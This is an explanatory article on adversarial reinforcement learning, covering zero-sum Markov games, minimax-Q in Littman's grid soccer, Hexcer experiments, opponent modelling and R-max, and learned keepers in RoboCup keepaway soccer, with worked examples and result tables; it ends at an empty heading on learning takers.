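# Adversarial agents in reinforcement learning: from keepaway soccer to policies trained against a learned opponent

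## Agents, opponents and zero-sum games

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent may play a video game or move the joints of a robot. An adversary is another learned program whose reward goes up when the agent's goes down. In a game such as soccer, the adversary is the opposing side. In robotics, engineers usually add the adversary themselves. They let it shove the robot, corrupt its sensor readings or choose its tasks during training, in the hope that the robot will cope better with trouble later. The same mathematics, which dates from the 1950s, describes both cases.

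### One learner in a fixed world

In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, described a toy version of soccer that illustrates the vocabulary. Two players stand on a four-by-five grid. On each move a player steps north, south, east or west, or stands still, and a player who carries the ball into the correct goal scores a point. Suppose for now that only the attacker learns, while the defender follows a fixed rule, such as moving at random.

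A *state* is everything about the present that bears on what happens next. Here that means where the two players stand and which of them has the ball, so there are 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. An *action* is one of the five moves. A *policy* tells the agent what to do in each state. A deterministic policy names one action per state, and a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

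r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. Littman set it to 0.9, so a goal on the present move adds 1 to the return and a goal ten moves later adds about 0.35. One can also read γ as the chance that play continues after each move. Littman points out that without discounting, some games have no optimal policy, because a player always does better by putting off a risky move a little longer.

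A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The defender's habits, like the bounce of the ball, are part of the transition probabilities, and he is not a player in this model.

Murphy (2024) notes in the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic optimal policy. Q(s, a) denotes the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If Q is 0.6 for stepping east and 0.4 for stepping south, choosing between them by coin flip gives an expected return of 0.5. An average never exceeds the largest value in it, so the agent can take the best action in every state without reducing its return. Being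 predictable doesn't reduce its return either, because there is no opponent to exploit the pattern.

### A second player

If the defender also learns, the next state and the reward depend on what both players do, and the model becomes a *Markov game*. If one player's reward is always the other's loss, it is a *zero-sum Markov game*. Littman's *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* explains that a Markov decision process is the special case in which the second player has only one choice in every state. Littman had thought of the game as a generalization of the decision process, but later found that the game came first. Shapley (1953) published it in *Stochastic Games* four years before Markov decision processes appeared. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), Shapley also proved that such a game has an equilibrium in which each player's policy depends only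 on the current state.

The learner that training should make good and robust is the *protagonist*. Write μ for its policy, ν for the adversary's, and E for the average over all the chance in the game and in the two policies. The protagonist's problem is then

max over μ, min over ν, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

For each policy μ that the protagonist might adopt, the inner minimization gives the adversary that drives the protagonist's return lowest. The outer maximization then gives the μ whose lowest return is highest.

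Littman judges a policy by its worst opponent rather than an average one because in many Markov games no policy is best against every opponent. Ranking policies therefore requires a rule about which opponent they will face, and the worst-case rule doesn't require guessing. The rule is conservative, since it ranks a policy that can force a draw against anyone above one that beats some opponents easily and loses badly to others.

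### What rock, paper, scissors shows

A *best response* is a policy that earns the highest return against a given, fixed policy. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) sets out how fixing one player's policy turns the Markov game into a Markov decision process. The fixed player becomes part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can be used to find a best response. There may be several best responses to the same policy, but they all earn the same return.

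Rock, paper, scissors is a zero-sum game with a single state. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. "Always rock" scores −1 a round against its best response, "always paper". A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each does better, but still averages −0.25 a round against "always paper", losing half the rounds and winning a quarter. The uniform mixture, which plays each move a third of the time, averages exactly 0 against every opponent.

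Littman shows how to calculate this mixture. Suppose the player can guarantee a score of v. Against rock, the player's score is the probability of playing paper minus the probability of playing scissors, and this must be at least v. The other two opposing moves give similar conditions. The three scores sum to zero, so v cannot be above 0. When v is 0, the conditions force the three probabilities to be equal. The problem has the same form in larger games, but solving it requires a computer and a technique called linear programming.

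When both players use the uniform mixture, neither gains by changing alone. A pair of policies with that property is an *equilibrium*, and the return that the protagonist earns there is the *value* of the game, which is 0 here. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all have the same value. With finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium always exists, and swapping the order of "max" and "min" in the protagonist's problem doesn't change the result. A player who announces "one third each" before the round therefore gives the opponent no advantage. If both players must use deterministic policies, the order matters, because whoever announces first loses 1.

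Current work on robust training still starts from this result. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) frames training as this max–min problem, with the same requirement that states and actions be finite. A simulated robot's joint angles and motor forces vary continuously, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. Even where an equilibrium exists, a given training procedure may not reach it.

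*Exploitability* measures how far a policy's expected payoff falls below the value of the game when it plays against a best response. "Always rock" has exploitability 1, the mixture with probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter has 0.25, and the uniform mixture has 0. Published figures for a pair of policies follow different conventions. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds the two players' shortfalls, while Murphy averages them, so two players who both always choose rock score 2 under the first convention and 1 under the second.

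Computing exploitability exactly is infeasible in a large game, because finding a true best response means going through the whole tree of possible play. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent that approximates the best response. In small games, their estimate converged to the true exploitability. In large ones, the trained opponent learned to exploit even an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for mastering board games through self-play. A trained opponent that wins has demonstrated a weakness, but one that fails may just have learned badly, so the true exploitability can be higher than the estimate.

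An equilibrium policy is hard to beat but not necessarily good at beating others. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. The equilibrium player gives up those extra wins to ensure that no opponent can beat it on average.

### Why the players may have to randomize

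Mixing actions never helps in a Markov decision process, but the solution to rock, paper, scissors is to play each action with equal probability. The argument about averages fails here because the reply that produces the worst case depends on the policy. Each of the three deterministic policies has a worst case of −1, but against a different reply: paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. The opponent can make only one of these replies in a round, and against the equal mixture any reply wins a third of the time, loses a third and draws a third. The mixture's worst case is therefore an expected payoff of 0, which is better than the worst case of any deterministic policy.

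On the soccer grid, a player who tries to step onto an occupied square loses the ball to the player standing there, so a defender can win it by standing where the attacker wants to go. Littman shows a position in which a clever defender can block any deterministic choice by the attacker indefinitely, but an attacker who chooses at random between standing still and stepping south is certain to find an opening. Randomness helps because the two players choose at the same time. In games with alternating turns, such as backgammon or tic-tac-toe, each player knows the other's last move before replying, and a deterministic policy can do as well as any random one.

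An agent that trains against a fixed opponent is solving a Markov decision process, so it never needs to randomize and often settles on a policy that the next opponent can predict. Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, addresses this by solving a small matrix game in every state.

### Learning while the opponent learns

If both players learn at once, neither faces a fixed environment. For example, if an attacker learns that running down the left wing usually ends in a goal, the defender may learn to cover the left. The same action in the same state now has different probabilities of success, so the attacker's earlier experience is no longer a reliable guide. Such an environment is called *non-stationary*. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a moving learning target. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms are proven to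 converge only in a stationary environment, as *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, so the proof doesn't apply when both players learn. In practice, the players can go round in circles, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, even though each change is an improvement against the current opponent. Murphy gives a mathematical version for games with two players and two actions each. If both players keep adjusting their probabilities in whatever direction raises their own reward, they may never settle, but if they do, they have found an equilibrium.

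Most modern agents learn by a *policy gradient* method. The policy is a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates whether each action led to a better or worse return than is usual from that state. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the better actions more probable, and repeats the process many times. The estimates are noisy, and too large a step on a bad estimate can ruin a working policy. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) reduces this risk by limiting how far the whole distribution over actions may shift in one update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler related method, uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction the estimate favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

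The optimizers TRPO and PPO contain nothing specific to opponents, but both have been used to train adversaries. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) used TRPO to train both a simulated robot and the adversary that pushes it, reversing the sign of the reward for the adversary. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train opponents for simulated sumo wrestlers and penalty kickers.

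### Rule-bound and perturbing adversaries

The definitions so far don't distinguish a defender from a gust of wind, because both are a ν that lowers the protagonist's return. In practice, it matters a good deal what the adversary can affect.

A *rule-bound opponent* acts only through the moves the game allows a player. Gleave and colleagues explain this restriction with self-driving cars. A pedestrian can change what a car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot alter arbitrary pixels or make a building vanish. A *perturbing adversary* can go beyond a player's moves and change the forces on the protagonist's body, the actions it carries out, the observations it receives or the task it has to do. Pinto and colleagues call such abilities "super-powers". Their framework runs in a simulator, so the adversary can do things that the robot cannot, such as suddenly changing the friction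 of the floor or the mass of a limb.

A rule-bound opponent is usually meant to win, or to train a protagonist that wins. The protagonist will meet real opponents under the same rules, so low exploitability is valuable in itself. Engineers use a perturbing adversary to find weaknesses and repair them, but they don't expect the robot to meet such an adversary outside the laboratory. Pinto and colleagues wanted a walking robot that learns on one surface and still walks on a slipperier one. They reasoned that an error in the simulator acts on the robot much like an extra force, an idea they took from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to withstand disturbances.

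Engineers who design a game with a perturbing adversary must also decide how strong the adversary is. They set a *perturbation budget*, which limits how much the adversary may change, for instance by capping the force it may apply. Pinto and colleagues observe that training with a budget of zero is ordinary reinforcement learning, and that an adversary with an unreasonably large budget can always stop the protagonist from doing its task. The usefulness of an equilibrium therefore depends on how sensible the budget is. The equilibrium also doesn't determine the protagonist's *nominal performance*, the return it earns when no adversary is present, which may matter most to the owner of a robot on an ordinary floor.

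An opponent that must follow the game's rules can also search for weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues took fully trained agents, held their policies fixed and trained an opponent against each of these agents, called *victims*. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the game reduces to a Markov decision process, and the opponent only needs to approach a best response to that policy. It need not be good at the game in general, just as "always paper" beats "always rock" in every round but loses every round to "always scissors".

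## Learning to play against an opponent in grid soccer

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state and each of the agent's own moves. After every step, the agent shifts one entry slightly toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the new state, which is the largest entry for that state. The table does not distinguish between the opponent's moves, so their effects are averaged into the estimates for the agent's own moves.

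Littman's minimax-Q adds the opponent's move as a third index to the Q-table. Q(s, a, o) estimates the return when the agent plays a, the opponent plays o and both play optimally from then on. The soccer grid has 760 states, so the table has 19,000 entries, compared with 3,800 for Q-learning. Because the agent controls only one of the two moves, minimax-Q defines the value of a state as the highest expected return the agent can guarantee by choosing the probabilities of its moves, rather than as the largest entry.

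### Solving one state

Uther and Veloso (2003), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, work through a state in which the agent has two moves and the opponent three. (They wrote the paper in 1997 and issued it unrevised six years later.) The entries are the agent's expected returns:

| | Agent's first move | Agent's second move |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's first move | 500 | 175 |
| Opponent's second move | 150 | 450 |
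| Opponent's third move | 375 | 200 |

An agent that always plays its first move can be sure of only 150, and one that always plays its second can be sure of 175. Suppose instead that it plays the first move with probability p. Its expected return is then

- 175 + 325p against the opponent's first move,
- 450 − 300p against the second,
- 200 + 175p against the third.

Each expression is a straight line in p, and the agent is guaranteed only the lowest of the three. That minimum is highest where the second and third lines cross, at p ≈ 0.53, with a return of about 292. The opponent's first move would give the agent about 346 at that mixture, so a well-informed opponent never uses that move.

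With five moves a side nobody can draw the picture, but a linear program finds the same point. It looks for probabilities π(s, a) and a number v that make v as large as possible, subject to

Σₐ π(s, a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every opposing move o.

The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. The resulting v is the state's value, V(s), and π(s, ·) is the agent's policy in that state.

Learning alternates between this calculation and an update of the table. When the players have chosen a and o in state s, and the agent has received reward r and arrived in state s′, it sets

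Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α (r + γV(s′)).

The learning rate α controls how far one experience moves the entry. For example, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an entry of 0.50 becomes (1 − 0.1) × 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.70) = 0.513 if nobody scores and the next state is worth 0.70. The agent then solves the linear program for s again and stores the new π and V. In Littman's experiment, α started at 1 and shrank to 0.01 over a million steps. The agent moved at random a fifth of the time to explore, and otherwise drew its moves from π.

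Solving a linear program at every step takes a lot of computation, as Littman acknowledged. It is unnecessary in games with alternating turns, since the agent can just take the move whose worst reply is least bad. In 1994 he had no proof that the table would converge to the right values. Littman recalls in his retrospective that he and Csaba Szepesvári later worked out sufficient conditions for convergence, and that minimax-Q meets them. The guarantee requires the players to keep trying every pair of moves in every state, which is demanding in practice.

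### Champions and challengers

Littman trained four soccer players for a million steps each. Two used minimax-Q, one against an opponent that moved at random (MR) and one against another minimax-Q learner with its own table (MM). The other two used Q-learning, one against the random opponent (QR) and one against another Q-learner with its own table (QQ). He then stopped all learning and played each policy for 100,000 steps against the random player, and again against a hand-written deterministic player with simple rules for scoring and blocking. Each step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, which stood in for the discount factor.

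In the third, harsher test, Littman held each policy fixed as a "champion" and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. Q-learning is enough here because the champion doesn't change. Gleave and colleagues' attacks likewise train an adversary against a frozen neural-network policy.

| Policy | Won against random player | Won against hand-built player | Won against its challenger | Games completed against its challenger |
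|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% | 4,300 |
| MM | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% | 4,400 |
| QR | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 5,500 |
| QQ | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% | 1,200 |

The four policies do about equally well against the random player. Their results differ against the hand-built player, but the ranking is misleading. QQ looks best, but Littman found on inspection that it had by luck learned a defence that was perfect against that particular opponent. QR had settled on an unsuitable strategy, and he thought a slightly different opponent would have reversed their order. Every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, and the challengers learned it, so neither Q-learning policy scored a goal against its challenger.

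The minimax-Q policies did much better, though not as well as theory predicts. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy would break even with any challenger. Littman describes MM as beatable "but only barely so", which understates its weakness, since it lost five games in eight. He attributes MR's shortfall to incomplete convergence after a million steps. The gap between MR and MM also suggests incomplete convergence, because a fully trained minimax-Q agent should play equally well whatever opponent it trained against.

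The win percentages also exaggerate the contrast because they ignore how often either side scored. Each completed game ends with one goal. In 100,000 steps, QQ scored no goals and conceded about 1,200. MR scored about 1,500 and conceded about 2,800, a deficit of roughly 1,300, and MM's deficit was about 1,100. On goal difference, QQ was about as hard to exploit as the minimax-Q policies because it conceded so few goals, while QR was far worse, with a deficit of 5,500. The experiment shows convincingly that a predictable attack fails against an opponent trained against it. It is weaker evidence that minimax-Q produces a better player overall than training two Q-learners together, particularly as QQ's strong defence may have been due to luck.

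### Hexcer, where nobody stops learning

Uther and Veloso wanted a larger game and a different test, so they used Hexcer, which is soccer on a hexagonal grid. Both players move at once, each in one of six directions, and neither may choose to stand still. The ball starts loose and goes to the first player to reach it. If both players try to enter the same cell, one is picked at random to get in, and that player takes the ball if either was carrying it. A game ends when the ball enters a goal, and own goals count. Littman recalls another reason for the hexagons, though he hadn't found it in print. He thinks Uther argued that play on the rectangular grid never leaves the middle of the field.

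Uther and Veloso had two algorithms with no prior knowledge of the game play each other 100,000 times, with both learning throughout. They counted wins in the first 50,000 games to measure learning speed and in the second 50,000 to measure final skill, and repeated each match 20 times. They kept the learning rate constant, which gives up the guarantee of convergence but lets a player keep adjusting to a changing opponent.

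Plain Q-learning led minimax-Q throughout, by a large margin in the first half and a small one in the second. This is partly because minimax-Q has a larger table to fill. With six moves available to each player, it has 36 entries per state, while Q-learning has six.

A less obvious cause is the entries that minimax-Q hasn't yet filled. Uther and Veloso's tables started at zero. Suppose the agent scores for the first time, by chance, while the defender steps east. The entry for that pair of moves rises, but the entries for the defender's five other moves are still zero. Because the agent values the state by the worst case, the state's value also stays at zero. The agent has to see the defender fail with every possible move before the value of the win spreads back by even one state. Uther and Veloso worked around this by treating each untried entry as equal to the lowest tried entry for the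 same agent move. They judged minimax-Q "almost useless" without a fix of this kind.

Littman's agents started with every Q-table entry set to 1, the value of a goal. An opponent's reply that the agent hasn't seen then looks good for the agent, so it doesn't lower the value of a promising move. Some of minimax-Q's trouble in Hexcer therefore probably came from starting the entries at zero rather than from the minimax rule.

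Uther and Veloso's main explanation is that the learner didn't need an explicit mixture of moves. Q-learning picks one best move per state, but every goal scored or conceded updates the values in its table, so the best move keeps changing. Over many games, this produces a spread of moves that roughly resembles the optimal mixture. If the best move changes fast enough, the player is hard to exploit, at least for an opponent that is also learning from experience.

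### Modelling the opponent's habits

Minimax-Q learns a policy for playing a perfect opponent, even when the actual one is poor. Uther and Veloso designed opponent-modelling Q-learning to take advantage of weaker play. It uses the same table Q(s, a, o) as minimax-Q, and also counts how often the opponent has chosen each move in each state. The agent weights the entries by those frequencies and plays the move with the highest average.

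In the state from their example, suppose the counts put the opponent's three moves at 20%, 30% and 50%. The agent's first move then earns

0.2 × 500 + 0.3 × 150 + 0.5 × 375 = 332.5

on average, and its second earns 270. It plays the first move every time. The minimax mixture would earn about 303 against the same opponent, so the model is worth roughly 30 a visit while it remains accurate. If the opponent switches to its second move, the first move earns 150, and the mixture still earns 292.

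Game theorists call this way of choosing *fictitious play*. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, trace it to a 1951 paper by Brown. If two players use it against each other in a game with a single state and known payoffs, the frequencies of their moves converge to the equilibrium mixture, although at any given moment each player has settled on a single move.

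In Hexcer, opponent modelling beat minimax-Q in both halves of the match. Q-learning learned slightly faster than opponent modelling but ended up the weaker player. Uther and Veloso attribute opponent modelling's advantage to faster adjustment. A change in the opponent's habits alters the counts directly, but it affects Q-learning's play only after it has changed the estimated returns. That advantage should shrink with time if the counts cover the whole history. In the example, an agent with 100 observations in the proportions 20, 30 and 50 would need 21 rounds to abandon its first move after the opponent switched, and one with 1,000 observations would need 209.

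Prioritized sweeping, another algorithm in the same tournament, beat all of these. It stores every transition it has seen and first updates the entries whose inputs have changed most. Uther and Veloso allowed it two updates per move and Q-learning only one, but they attribute its success mainly to how little experience it wastes. In a plain Q-learner's early games, nearly every update replaces a zero with a zero. Versions that generalized across similar states learned even faster. An attacker with a clear run at goal can score wherever the defender is standing behind it, but a learner that uses a table must learn this separately for each of the defender's positions. The Hexcer matches therefore measured, in good part, how quickly an algorithm learns, which has little to do with whether its policy is safe.

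### Judging a policy frozen or still learning

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) complained in a survey that it was unclear which problem research on multi-agent reinforcement learning was addressing. The two soccer papers, for example, address different problems. Littman asked how badly a finished policy can lose to an opponent trained to beat it, and Uther and Veloso asked which learner wins more games while both are learning. Their results are compatible. Uther and Veloso say that their opponent-modelling player would fail like Q-learning if someone froze its policy and trained a challenger against it.

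The argument for letting the agent keep learning during testing is that freezing it is artificial. An agent that is still learning can correct itself if it plays one move too often and starts to lose, so it may not need a stochastic policy. In his retrospective, Littman accepts that separating training from testing is awkward, but he still thinks it is reasonable to want a learning algorithm to produce a good policy that no longer learns. Researchers expect this in supervised learning and single-agent reinforcement learning, and he sees no obvious reason why games should be different. He concludes that both kinds of test are useful.

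His 1994 paper contains a stronger argument, which applies even when the agent keeps learning. An agent that always adapts can be exploited by an opponent who first teaches it a bad policy, so adaptation can replace randomness only as long as the opponent can't work out what the agent has learned. Suppose, in the payoff example, that the opponent knows the agent uses fictitious play and keeps the same counts. It can then predict the agent's next move. Whenever the agent is about to play its first move, the opponent plays its own second and holds the agent to 150. When the counts lead the agent to switch to its second move, the opponent plays its first and holds it to 175. The agent never earns more than 175 in a round, although the fixed mixture would have guaranteed it an average of 292.

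Bab and Brafman describe a similar weakness in WoLF, short for "win or learn fast". WoLF keeps values only for the agent's own moves and shifts probability toward whichever looks best, in small steps while it is winning and large ones while it is losing. It needs no linear programs, and it explicitly randomizes. An opponent who knows the method could still play a decoy policy until WoLF's learning rate has decayed, then switch to a best response.

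The right test depends on how people will use the policy. If a company ships an agent and never updates it, the agent should be tested against challengers, since its opponents will have time to study it. If an agent plays a long series against the same rival, the rewards it collects while learning also count, and a defensive policy that takes a million steps to learn may come too late.

### What the opponent lets the agent see

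Littman later acknowledged a flaw in his test. What minimax-Q learns depends on which positions the opponent lets it reach, and an opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to help. If the opponent keeps the agent in a small part of the game during training, the agent may play very badly when a challenger takes it elsewhere. Uther and Veloso make the same criticism, noting that the agent can explore its own moves but not the other player's. They therefore expected minimax-Q to learn better from a random opponent, which eventually tries everything, than from a perfect one, which never makes certain moves. Littman's scores lean slightly the other way, with 37.5% for the policy trained against another learner and 35.0% for the one trained against the random player. He explains that a strong opponent concentrates practice on the positions that matter.

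Bab and Brafman's experiments show how much an opponent can limit what an agent learns. In their "wall game", an attacker tries to get past a defender to the far column of a three-by-three grid. When minimax-Q played four million rounds against a copy of itself, both sides came close to equilibrium. The attacker's estimated value for both players standing still in the opening position reached 966, close to the correct value of 1,053. When the defender used a different algorithm, R-max, the same estimate ended between 204 and 517, depending on R-max's settings. All the estimates started at zero, although every step gives the attacker a reward of at least 15, so estimates for rarely tried moves stay too low. The agent then avoids those moves and never learns that they are better than estimated.

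R-max builds a model of the game from experience and fills in the largest possible reward wherever it has too few observations. It then plays the equilibrium policy of this model, which draws it toward unexplored parts of the game. Either it reaches them and learns something new, or the opponent keeps it in parts it knows well, where its policy is close to optimal. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, who devised the algorithm in 2002, proved that the number of steps in which it fails to play near-optimally grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

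In the wall game, R-max playing against itself gathered enough observations for only about 830 of the 1,200 combinations of state and moves, but its opening mixed strategy still matched the equilibrium to within 0.002. When it attacked against a minimax-Q defender, it gathered enough for between 249 and 391 combinations. Littman now considers R-max's method of counting mistakes over an agent's whole lifetime arguably better than either a frozen test or endless relearning, because it removes the split between training and testing and the agent still learns the intended stochastic policy.

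Few games are small enough for such guarantees to be useful in practice. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, study what happens when training has to stop after the agent has seen only a fraction of the states. In a one-player problem, if the learned values are consistent across all the states that the final policy visits, they correctly predict what the policy will earn, even if a better policy exists. This no longer holds with two players, because the opponent can lead play into states that training never reached. The agent may then earn much less than its learned values predict.

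They demonstrate this in Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid, using a scenario with about a billion states. The two sides take turns, so neither has to randomize. After ordinary training, the red side's policy earned less than its table predicted against some of 16 opponents that experts had written by hand, while the blue side's policy happened not to. The 16 opponents were then added to the training games, and training stopped only when the agent was meeting no new states and its values had stopped changing. That took about 500,000 games, and afterwards both sides earned at least what their tables predicted against all 16. The guarantee covers only those opponents, so one trained from scratch might still hold either policy below its predicted earnings.

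## Keepaway soccer: keepers, takers and what each side learns

In the simulator used by RoboCup, an international robot-soccer competition, players' positions and speeds vary continuously, so a table with an entry for every state is impractical. Each player gets a noisy view of the field every 150 milliseconds and can turn, dash or kick every 100 milliseconds. A separate program controls each player, and teammates can communicate only through the simulator, which limits how much they can send and how far.

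A full soccer match has 22 players, too many for the learning methods of the time. In 2001, Stone and Sutton proposed a smaller game in *Keepaway Soccer* on which researchers could compare methods. Three *keepers* try to hold the ball against two *takers* in a square region 20 metres on each side. The takers start together in one corner and a keeper starts in each of the other three, with the ball beside one of the keepers. An episode ends when a taker has held the ball for a set time or the ball leaves the region. The keepers try to make each episode last as long as possible, while the takers try to end it quickly.

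### What a keeper decides

In *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway* (Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann, 2005), hand-written routines control most of a keeper's behaviour. A keeper without the ball runs to it if no teammate can get there sooner, and otherwise moves into open space. A keeper learns only what to do when it has the ball, which is either to hold it and shield it from the takers or to pass to one of its two teammates.

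The keeper bases this choice on 13 state variables, calculated from the players' positions:

- the distance of each of the five players from the centre of the region (5 variables),
- the distance from the keeper with the ball to each of the other four players (4),
- the distance from each teammate to the nearest taker (2),
- for each teammate, the smallest angle between the line of the pass and the line from the ball-holder to a taker (2).

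A small angle means that a taker stands close to the line of the pass.

Holding usually takes one time step of a tenth of a second, and then the keeper chooses again. A pass takes several steps, because the keeper has to position the ball and then kick it. A model that allows actions of different lengths is called a *semi-Markov decision process*. The keeper's reward for an action is the number of time steps until its next decision or the end of the episode. These rewards add up to the time the team keeps the ball, so a keeper maximizes its return by prolonging the episode. Stone and colleagues did not discount later rewards, since every episode ends.

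A taker that learns gets the keepers' reward with the sign reversed, so keepaway is a zero-sum game between two teams. The takers are opponents bound by the game's rules. Teammates learn separately, each from its own experience.

### Sarsa(λ) with tile coding

The keepers learn by *Sarsa*, whose name comes from the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Like Q-learning, it learns estimates Q(s, a). After the keeper has received reward r and chosen its next action a′ in the new state s′, Sarsa calculates the error

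δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and moves Q(s, a) by αδ, where α is the learning rate. For example, suppose a keeper expects a pass to be followed by 100 more time steps of possession. Its next decision comes 30 steps later, and it then expects another 90. The total of 120 exceeds the old estimate by 20, so with Stone and colleagues' learning rate of 0.125 the estimate rises to 102.5.

Sarsa uses the value of the action the keeper actually chose in s′, so it learns the value of the policy in use, including its random moves. The keepers took the highest-valued action 99% of the time and a random one otherwise. Q-learning would use the highest value available in s′, whichever action the keeper chose. When Stone and colleagues tried Q-learning, it needed 40 to 50 hours of simulated play to level off, compared with 15 to 20 for Sarsa. Its results also varied more from run to run, though its best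 policies were about as good.

The λ in Sarsa(λ) is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far back each correction reaches. With λ at 0, an error changes only the estimate for the latest decision. Higher values also pass part of the correction to earlier decisions, which may have contributed to the result. Stone and colleagues found that the value of λ made little difference and set it to 0 between decisions.

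A keeper hardly ever meets exactly the same 13 numbers twice, so it uses *tile coding* to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. The range of each variable is cut into intervals, called tiles, and the keeper learns a weight for each tile. Stone and colleagues made the tiles about 3 metres wide for distances and 10 degrees wide for angles. They laid 32 sets of tiles over each variable, each shifted from the last by 1/32 of a tile. Every situation therefore falls in 32 × 13 = 416 tiles, and the estimate for an action is the sum of its weights for those tiles.

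A smaller example from their paper shows the effect with one variable, eight sets of 8-unit-wide tiles, a learning rate of 0.5 and weights that start at zero. The learner observes a return of 16 when the variable equals 8. The estimate at 8 rises halfway to that return, from 0 to 8. The estimate at 15 rises by only 1, because that point shares one of its eight tiles with the observed point. Estimates more than a tile's width away don't change. A single experience therefore changes the estimates for nearby values, but many experiences can still produce a sharp boundary.

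This design keeps the calculation small but loses some accuracy. Because it adds up separate contributions from the 13 variables, it cannot represent, for instance, a narrow passing angle that matters only when the taker is close. Jung and Polani (2007), in *Learning RoboCup-Keepaway with Kernels*, instead estimated values by comparing all 13 variables at once with a selection of stored examples. Their best method also reused old experience to evaluate new policies. Against takers that followed the same fixed rules, its keepers held the ball for about 20 seconds, compared with about 15 for Jung and Polani's own implementation of Sarsa with tile coding.

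### How long the keepers hold the ball

Stone and colleagues compared the learned policies with three others: always holding the ball, choosing at random and following a hand-coded rule for when to pass. In their first experiments, players could see in every direction without error. They then restored the simulator's normal conditions, in which a player sees only a 90-degree cone and judges distant objects less precisely. The table gives average episode lengths for three keepers against two takers on the 20-metre field.

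| Keepers' policy | Full, exact vision | Limited, noisy vision |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 4.8 s | 4.9 s |
| Random | 5.5 s | 6.1 s |
| Hand-coded | 5.6 s | 9.6 s |
| Learned | about 15 s | 9.6–11.1 s |

With full vision, the learned keepers held the ball nearly three times as long as the hand-coded ones. With limited vision, their lead almost vanished, partly because they did worse and partly because Stone and colleagues had written a better hand-coded policy. That policy passes when a teammate is open enough, judged by the distance to the nearest taker and the angle of the pass. It kept the ball for 8.2 seconds with its initial settings and 9.6 seconds after about 30 combinations were tried.

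Limited vision also forced a keeper to spend time looking around. Each player gave a fresh observation a confidence of 1 and multiplied that confidence by 0.99 at every step without an update. After about seven seconds the confidence fell below 0.5, and the player stopped relying on the observation. A keeper that had lost track of its teammates held the ball and turned its head until it found them.

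The size of the field changed which policy was better. On a 30-metre field, the hand-coded keepers kept the ball for an average of 19.8 seconds and the learned ones for 18.2. On a 10-metre field, the hand-coded keepers averaged 2.7 seconds and the learned ones 3.7. Stone and colleagues suggest that a large field suits the obvious plan of waiting for the takers to approach and then passing to whoever is free. On a small field, the hand-coded keepers passed too often and missed passes. The learned keepers waited until the takers were about to converge, then kicked toward two teammates standing close together on the far side. If one missed the ball, the other usually reached it before a taker did.

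Larger teams took longer to train. Performance levelled off after roughly 15 hours of simulated play with three keepers against two takers, 30 hours with four against three and 70 hours with five against four. The learned keepers beat all three benchmarks at each size. Kuhlmann and Stone, in *Progress in Learning 3 vs. 2 Keepaway*, found that much of the difficulty came from the keepers learning simultaneously. A keeper learned much faster beside two trained teammates than beside two that were still learning, although it ended up playing about equally well. Other learners therefore make the environment non-stationary even when they cooperate. The takers did not contribute to this problem because their rules never changed.

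Later work weakens the claim that learning beats hand-coding. In *Learning Complementary Multiagent Behaviors* (Kalyanakrishnan and Stone, 2010), keepers using a better-tuned hand-coded passing rule held the ball for 16.7 seconds, while keepers that learned when to pass held it for 14.9. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone also trained the keepers' movement without the ball, which earlier experiments had left to a fixed routine. Keepers that combined learned movement with the hand-coded passing rule held the ball for 16.9 seconds, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Keepers that learned both skills, in alternating blocks of episodes, held it for only 13.0.

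Hand-coded players also differ between experiments, so possession times are comparable only within the same set-up. Because earlier studies had used different basic skills and different fixed opponents, Stone, Kuhlmann and colleagues released a standard set of players in a later paper, also titled *Keepaway Soccer*. The hand-coded keepers in that release kept the ball for 8.3 seconds on the 20-metre field.

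### Takers that learn

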